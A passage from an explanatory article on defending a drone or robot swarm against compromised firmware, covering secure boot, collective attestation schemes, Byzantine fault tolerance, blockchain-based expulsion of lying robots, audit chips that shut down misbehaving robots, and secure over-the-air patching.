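Once an attacker controls a drone, the next defence is to detect or undo the change. With secure start-up, a small program in read-only memory checks the firmware's digital signature each time the drone is switched on, and runs only firmware the company has signed. This prevents an attacker from permanently replacing the firmware. A restart also clears malware that exists only in working memory, but an infected neighbour can then take the drone over again.

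In attestation, one device proves to another which software it is running. According to *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (2024), the first device usually sends a measurement of its software, and the second compares it with the expected value. Checking 100 drones one by one would take a long time, so Asokan and colleagues designed *SEDA*, in which neighbours check one another. They presented it as the first attestation scheme for swarms.

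The company's computer starts the check by sending a random number to any drone. That drone contacts its neighbours, they contact theirs, and the links form a tree that covers the swarm. Each drone calculates a hash (a short fingerprint) of its software and uses it to authenticate a reply to the drone above it in the tree. The drone above checks the reply against the fingerprint the company certified, adds the result to those from further down, and passes the totals up. The first drone signs the final totals. The company accepts the swarm only if the other 99 drones all passed and the first drone's fingerprint is correct.

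A compromised drone can't fake the right fingerprint, because the code that calculates it and the keys that authenticate it are in memory that other software can't alter. The drone can stay silent, but the scheme counts a silent drone as a failed one, so an ordinary loss of radio contact looks the same as an attack.

Asokan and colleagues simulated swarms of 10 to 1,000,000 devices. When the devices formed a tree, the time to check the swarm grew only logarithmically with its size. A later paper, *SEDAT* (2021), describes this as checking a million devices in seconds, but the time depends heavily on the chip. If the survey drones have 12 neighbours each and the tree is eight links deep, *SEDA*'s formula gives about 0.4 seconds of computing on a 24 MHz chip and just over a minute on an 8 MHz one, plus the time to send the messages. On either chip, most of the computing time goes to the first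 drone's signature.

That minute matters because the basic scheme needs the drones to keep the same neighbours throughout the check. A survey drone flying at 10 metres a second would cover 600 metres in that time. *PADS* (2018), which proposes a method for fast-changing swarms, criticises *SEDA* for needing full connectivity until the check ends. *ERASMUS* (2017) avoids part of the problem by having each device measure itself on a schedule, so the swarm doesn't have to stop and answer at the same moment.

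Sampling can shorten the check in a very large swarm. Asokan and colleagues calculate that with more than 100,000 devices, checking about 9 per cent gives a result within one percentage point at 95 per cent confidence. By the usual formula for sample sizes, the same precision in a swarm of 100 would require checking 99 drones. Sampling is also better for estimating how many drones have changed than for finding the first infected one.

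The company also has to decide how much detail it wants. *LIghtweight Swarm Attestation* (Carpent, ElDefrawy and colleagues, 2017) introduced a measure of this detail and two protocols, known as LISA, that provide different amounts. The detail can range from only whether the whole swarm is healthy to the state of every drone and how the drones connect. Reporting only the swarm's overall health takes less data, but the company can't isolate an infected drone if it doesn't know which one it is.

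*SCRAPS*, by Petzi, Ben Yahya and colleagues, replaces the central checker with a smart contract, a program that many computers run identically on a shared record called a blockchain. The manufacturer publishes the correct measurements there, each device submits its own, and anyone can look up the result. Devices can sleep or lose contact between checks. In simulations, the system handled up to 25,000 devices without bottlenecks and added about 15 per cent overhead to ordinary attestation. However, it needs a connection to the blockchain, which a swarm over a flooded valley may not have.

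A passed check also goes out of date. In these simulations, a device kept full trust for 300 seconds after passing, on the assumption that nobody could compromise it sooner. An attacker with a finished exploit could compromise a device in one minute. By the earlier worst-case estimate, malware could spread from one drone to 32 while the record still listed them all as trustworthy.

### Genuine software with a flaw in it

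The more basic limit is that attestation confirms which program a drone has, not whether the program is safe. If the company certified a program with a flaw in its radio code, all 100 drones would pass the check and be open to the same exploit. They might still pass after the attack, because an exploit assembled from code already in the program leaves that code, and so the program's fingerprint, unchanged. Asokan and colleagues left room in their design for future methods that could detect such attacks.

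Varied software makes the check harder, because 100 randomised versions have 100 correct fingerprints instead of one, and every patch replaces them all. *SEDA* could handle this, because each drone carries a certificate for its own software and shows it to its neighbours. But Petzi and colleagues found only two earlier schemes for groups that supported mixed devices, and wrote that most of the earlier schemes could not handle software updates. Randomising the program's memory layout at start-up causes less trouble, since every drone stores the same file, although it complicates any check of the program in working memory.

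*Swarm-Net* (2024) needs no copy of the firmware because it uses a neural network to learn what the devices' working memory normally looks like and how connected devices affect one another. It achieved an attestation rate of 99.96 per cent on authentic firmware. If the remaining 0.04 per cent are false alarms, checking all 100 members of a swarm would produce one about every 25 times. Grounding one drone after each false alarm would be tolerable, but grounding the whole swarm would not.

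### How many liars can a swarm outvote?

The swarm may also be able to keep working while some members are under an attacker's control. A Byzantine robot is one that may behave arbitrarily, including by lying. It can tell one neighbour that the eastern bank is finished and another that it isn't.

Suppose N drones have to agree on something, and up to f of them are Byzantine. Those f may never reply, so the others can't wait for more than N − f answers. But the silent drones may be honest ones with poor reception, in which case all f Byzantine drones are among those that answered. That leaves N − 2f honest answers against f false ones. The honest answers are in the majority only if

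N − 2f > f, or N > 3f

A swarm therefore needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f Byzantine drones, which means a swarm of 100 can tolerate up to 33. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, University of Washington course notes on a 1999 protocol by Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov, also gives 3f + 1 as the minimum.

Whether an allowance of 33 is generous depends on how an attacker compromises the drones. The figures below again assume that an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of breaking any one version of the software, and that the versions share no flaws.

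| How the drones fall | Chance of losing more than 33 |
|---|---|
| Each drone separately, with a 10% chance | about 7 in 10^11 |
| All together, through one shared program | 10% |
| In two equal groups with different programs | 19% |
| In groups of 34, 33 and 33 | 11% |
| In four equal groups | 5% |

A shared exploit raises the chance of losing too many drones from almost zero to 10 per cent. Using two programs increases the risk further, because losing either half of the swarm exceeds the limit. Three programs don't quite help, because one group must contain 34 drones, which is still over the limit. The company would need four programs for the swarm to survive any single exploit.

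Computer scientists have long known that this kind of voting needs voters that differ. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), a blog post about the same protocol, explains that separate implementations could keep one software error from affecting more than a third of the copies. It adds that this doesn't always work, for the reason Knight and Leveson's experiment showed.

### Voting robots out

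Some researchers want swarms to find and remove their Byzantine members rather than just outvote them. Volker Strobel and colleagues did this with a blockchain, with a copy stored on every robot. Their robots drove over a floor of black and white tiles and estimated what share was white. Each robot had to deposit tokens to submit an estimate. A smart contract on the blockchain rewarded estimates within 0.1 of the swarm's average and gave nothing for the rest, so a robot that kept submitting false estimates ran out of tokens and could no longer take part.

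In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026), Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, including Strobel, tested this method in a simulated swarm of eight robots that new robots could join. The true share of white tiles was 25 per cent, and the liars always reported zero. When the swarm began with honest robots and a liar joined every two minutes, it still found the right answer. When half the original robots were liars, it failed, because they pulled the average towards zero and the contract then rejected honest estimates of 25 per cent as too far from the average.

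Cleverer liars could defeat the method from a better starting point by exploiting another weakness that comes from a shared rule. Every robot could read the 0.1 limit in the smart contract, so these liars reported 0.09 below the average and gradually dragged it down.

Zakir and colleagues replaced the fixed rule with a vote. Each robot draws up its own list of suspects by a method the others can't see, and the swarm expels any robot that appears on at least half the lists. A newcomer has to submit a certain number of valid estimates before it may vote. When the requirement was ten instead of one, the swarm expelled fewer honest robots and made better estimates. When the Byzantine robots lied more cleverly, their share stayed at around a third. The team also demonstrated the system with real robots in a one-square-metre arena.

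A shared exploit would bypass the probation period, because it takes over robots that have already earned their votes. Once the attacker controlled half the voters, they could expel the honest robots. The vote may also come too late. Malware that doubled every minute would reach all 100 survey drones within seven minutes, while the robots voted about every eight minutes, or sooner if the smart contract prompted them.

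### Two small chips and an automatic shutdown

A swarm without defences can fail long before a third of its members turn Byzantine. In *RoboRebound*, Gandhi, Cai and colleagues (2025) simulated a flock of 125 robots that had to reach a destination among obstacles. Ten compromised robots posed as others and reported false positions between the honest robots and the goal. The honest robots held back to avoid collisions, and their neighbours reacted to them, so even robots that never heard from a compromised one stayed away from the goal. The researchers then examined 34 published methods of coordinating robots and found some form of this weakness in all of them.

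The RoboRebound defence lets a compromised robot misbehave for a short time and then shuts it down, rather than trying to hide the effects of the attack. This suits robots because they move at limited speed and usually need a few seconds to do serious damage.

Each robot gets two small chips whose programs nobody can change after manufacture. One sits between the sensors and the main computer, and the other between the main computer and the motors and radio. Each keeps a running fingerprint of everything that passes through it. The main computer keeps the full log, but if it alters an entry, the log no longer matches the fingerprint.

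At regular intervals, each robot sends its latest log to several neighbours. They feed the recorded sensor readings and messages into their own copies of the control program and check that it produces the recorded actions. A neighbour that finds no discrepancy returns a token, which soon expires. Each robot needs valid tokens from f_max + 1 others, so if the attacker controls at most f_max robots, at least one token comes from an honest robot. When a robot has too few valid tokens, the chip that controls its motors puts it into a safe mode. A survey drone's safe mode would have to be landing, since cutting the motors would make it fall.

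Gandhi and colleagues tested the protected system in a simulated flock of 25, with one robot compromised after 15 seconds. Without the defence, that robot kept the others away from the destination. With the defence, the robot briefly disturbed the formation, failed its audits and shut down, and the flock finished in roughly the same position as it would have without an attack. No honest robot shut down by mistake in any of their experiments. They did not run the protected system against the ten attackers in the flock of 125.

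This protection needs only modest resources. The two chips cost about €3 each and run 106 and 145 lines of code. With f_max set to three and ten neighbours per robot, the busier chip used at most about 17 per cent of its capacity. The log grew by about 0.8 kilobytes a second. Sending it to four auditors would take about 26 kilobits a second before overheads, which is more than the flock used for coordination but little for a modern radio.

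RoboRebound might also slow a worm, since a drone that sends an exploit to its neighbours is departing from its program. The simulated robots requested audits every four seconds, and a token has to last longer than that. By the earlier calculation for drones with 12 neighbours, an exploit that takes a minute per neighbour dies out if infected drones stop within about 5.5 seconds, so the shutdown could be just fast enough. It would be too slow for an exploit that takes ten seconds per neighbour, because infected drones would have to stop within 0.9 seconds.

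The protection depends on f_max. If the company sets it to three and an exploit takes over 60 of the 100 drones, an infected drone will have about seven infected neighbours on average, and any four of them can supply the tokens it needs. Setting f_max to 33 wouldn't work, because a drone would need 34 auditors and has only 12 drones in range. Unless other drones relay the logs, the highest possible setting is 11, which would leave a drone with no spare auditor if one lost contact.

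Identical software also causes a problem for the audits. Gandhi and colleagues considered an attacker who captures a few robots and reprograms them. If an exploit arrives in a radio message, the message goes into the log, and the auditor feeds it into a copy of the same flawed program. The copy may then make the same wrong moves as the infected drone, so the audit will find nothing wrong. The exploit might even take over the auditor. Different memory layouts would help if the auditor ran the copy separately from its flight controls, because the exploit would probably crash the copy, and the crash would reveal the attack.

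False GPS signals would pass the audit too. The chip next to the sensors can prove what the GPS receiver reported, but not where the drone was, so a deceived drone that follows its program still gets its tokens. The method also requires a control program that always responds to the same inputs in the same way, so it would not work with the random detours that Li and colleagues proposed.

### If the trusted parts share a flaw

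Adding the same two chips to every drone creates a new vulnerability that all the drones share. Gandhi and colleagues assume that the chips contain no exploitable bugs and that nobody extracts their secrets. All the robots also share one master key, which the chips use to receive a new key for each mission. If an attacker found a flaw that revealed those keys, infected drones could forge tokens from any number of neighbours. Similarly, a flaw in the measuring code in *SEDA*'s protected memory could let every infected drone report a clean program.

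Still, relying on 251 lines of code is much better than relying on a whole autopilot. Experts can read a program that short line by line, and perhaps prove mathematically that it does what it should. A second team could also write its own version independently, at far less cost than a second autopilot. The company could then put one version of the chips in half the drones and the other version in the rest, to limit the effect of a flaw in either. Each version would still need a separate master key.

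The permanence that protects the chips would also prevent the company from patching a flaw found after delivery. The company would have to replace the chips in all 100 drones, which would cost a little over €600 for parts and much more for labour.

### One patch for every drone

The main software is easier to repair, since a single patch fits every drone. *SwarmUpdate* (Geng, Givigi and colleagues, 2025) studies how to deliver a patch to a swarm that can't return to base. A drone called the updater carries the new software to the swarm. Each group of drones sends a leader to collect it, and the leader returns and passes it on to its followers. At every step, the sender waits for confirmation that each part of the update has arrived.

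In simulated swarms of up to 500 robots, half the robots needed an update of about 3 megabytes. At that size, the method was 47.7 per cent faster on average than gossip, in which every updated robot rebroadcasts the software to its neighbours. It was 78.3 per cent faster than a method in which robots bid for the data. With no lost messages, the reported averages work out at about 97 seconds for a swarm of 100 and 95 seconds for one of 500. Larger swarms took no longer because the groups updated at the same time.

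The update in these tests was a new learned model for recognising weather. Geng and colleagues also tried changing only part of the model, which cut the update from 2.9 to 0.8 megabytes, so that it would arrive sooner, but lowered the model's accuracy from 72.7 to 67.6 per cent. The mapping company might accept lower accuracy if it urgently needed to correct how the drones recognised flooded houses. It couldn't make the same trade with a patch for the radio program, because a patch either removes the flaw or doesn't.

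Fast delivery wouldn't be enough to stop an outbreak, because the patch has to exist first. The automatic system in the Air Force tests needed 11.5 minutes on average to produce one for the rover. By then, malware that doubled every minute would already have controlled all 100 drones for more than four minutes. An update in flight is therefore more useful for a flaw that the company discovers before an attacker uses it.

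The update channel is also an attractive target because it is designed to put new software on every drone, so an attacker who controls it doesn't need to find a flaw in the radio program. The acknowledgements in *SwarmUpdate* confirm that the data arrived, but each drone also has to check the company's digital signature, which the Ecovacs vacuums failed to do for their updates. If the drones check signatures, a compromised leader can't alter the software it passes on, but it can still withhold the update and report that its followers have installed it.

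Attestation then lets the company find any drone that missed the patch, or that an attacker has returned to an older release with a known flaw. In *SEDA*, a device that installs an update sends its neighbours the new certificate and then proves that it is running the new program. The drones should also refuse any version with a lower number than their own, because old releases still carry genuine signatures.

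The signature check leaves the company with one key that can change the software on every drone. The company could require two employees to sign each release with separate keys, so that an attacker who stole one key could not sign a release alone. It could also update ten drones first and watch them fly, which would keep a faulty or malicious release from grounding all 100. If the release fixed a flaw, the other 90 would still have it in the meantime, and an attacker who obtained the patch could find the flaw by comparing the patch with the old program.
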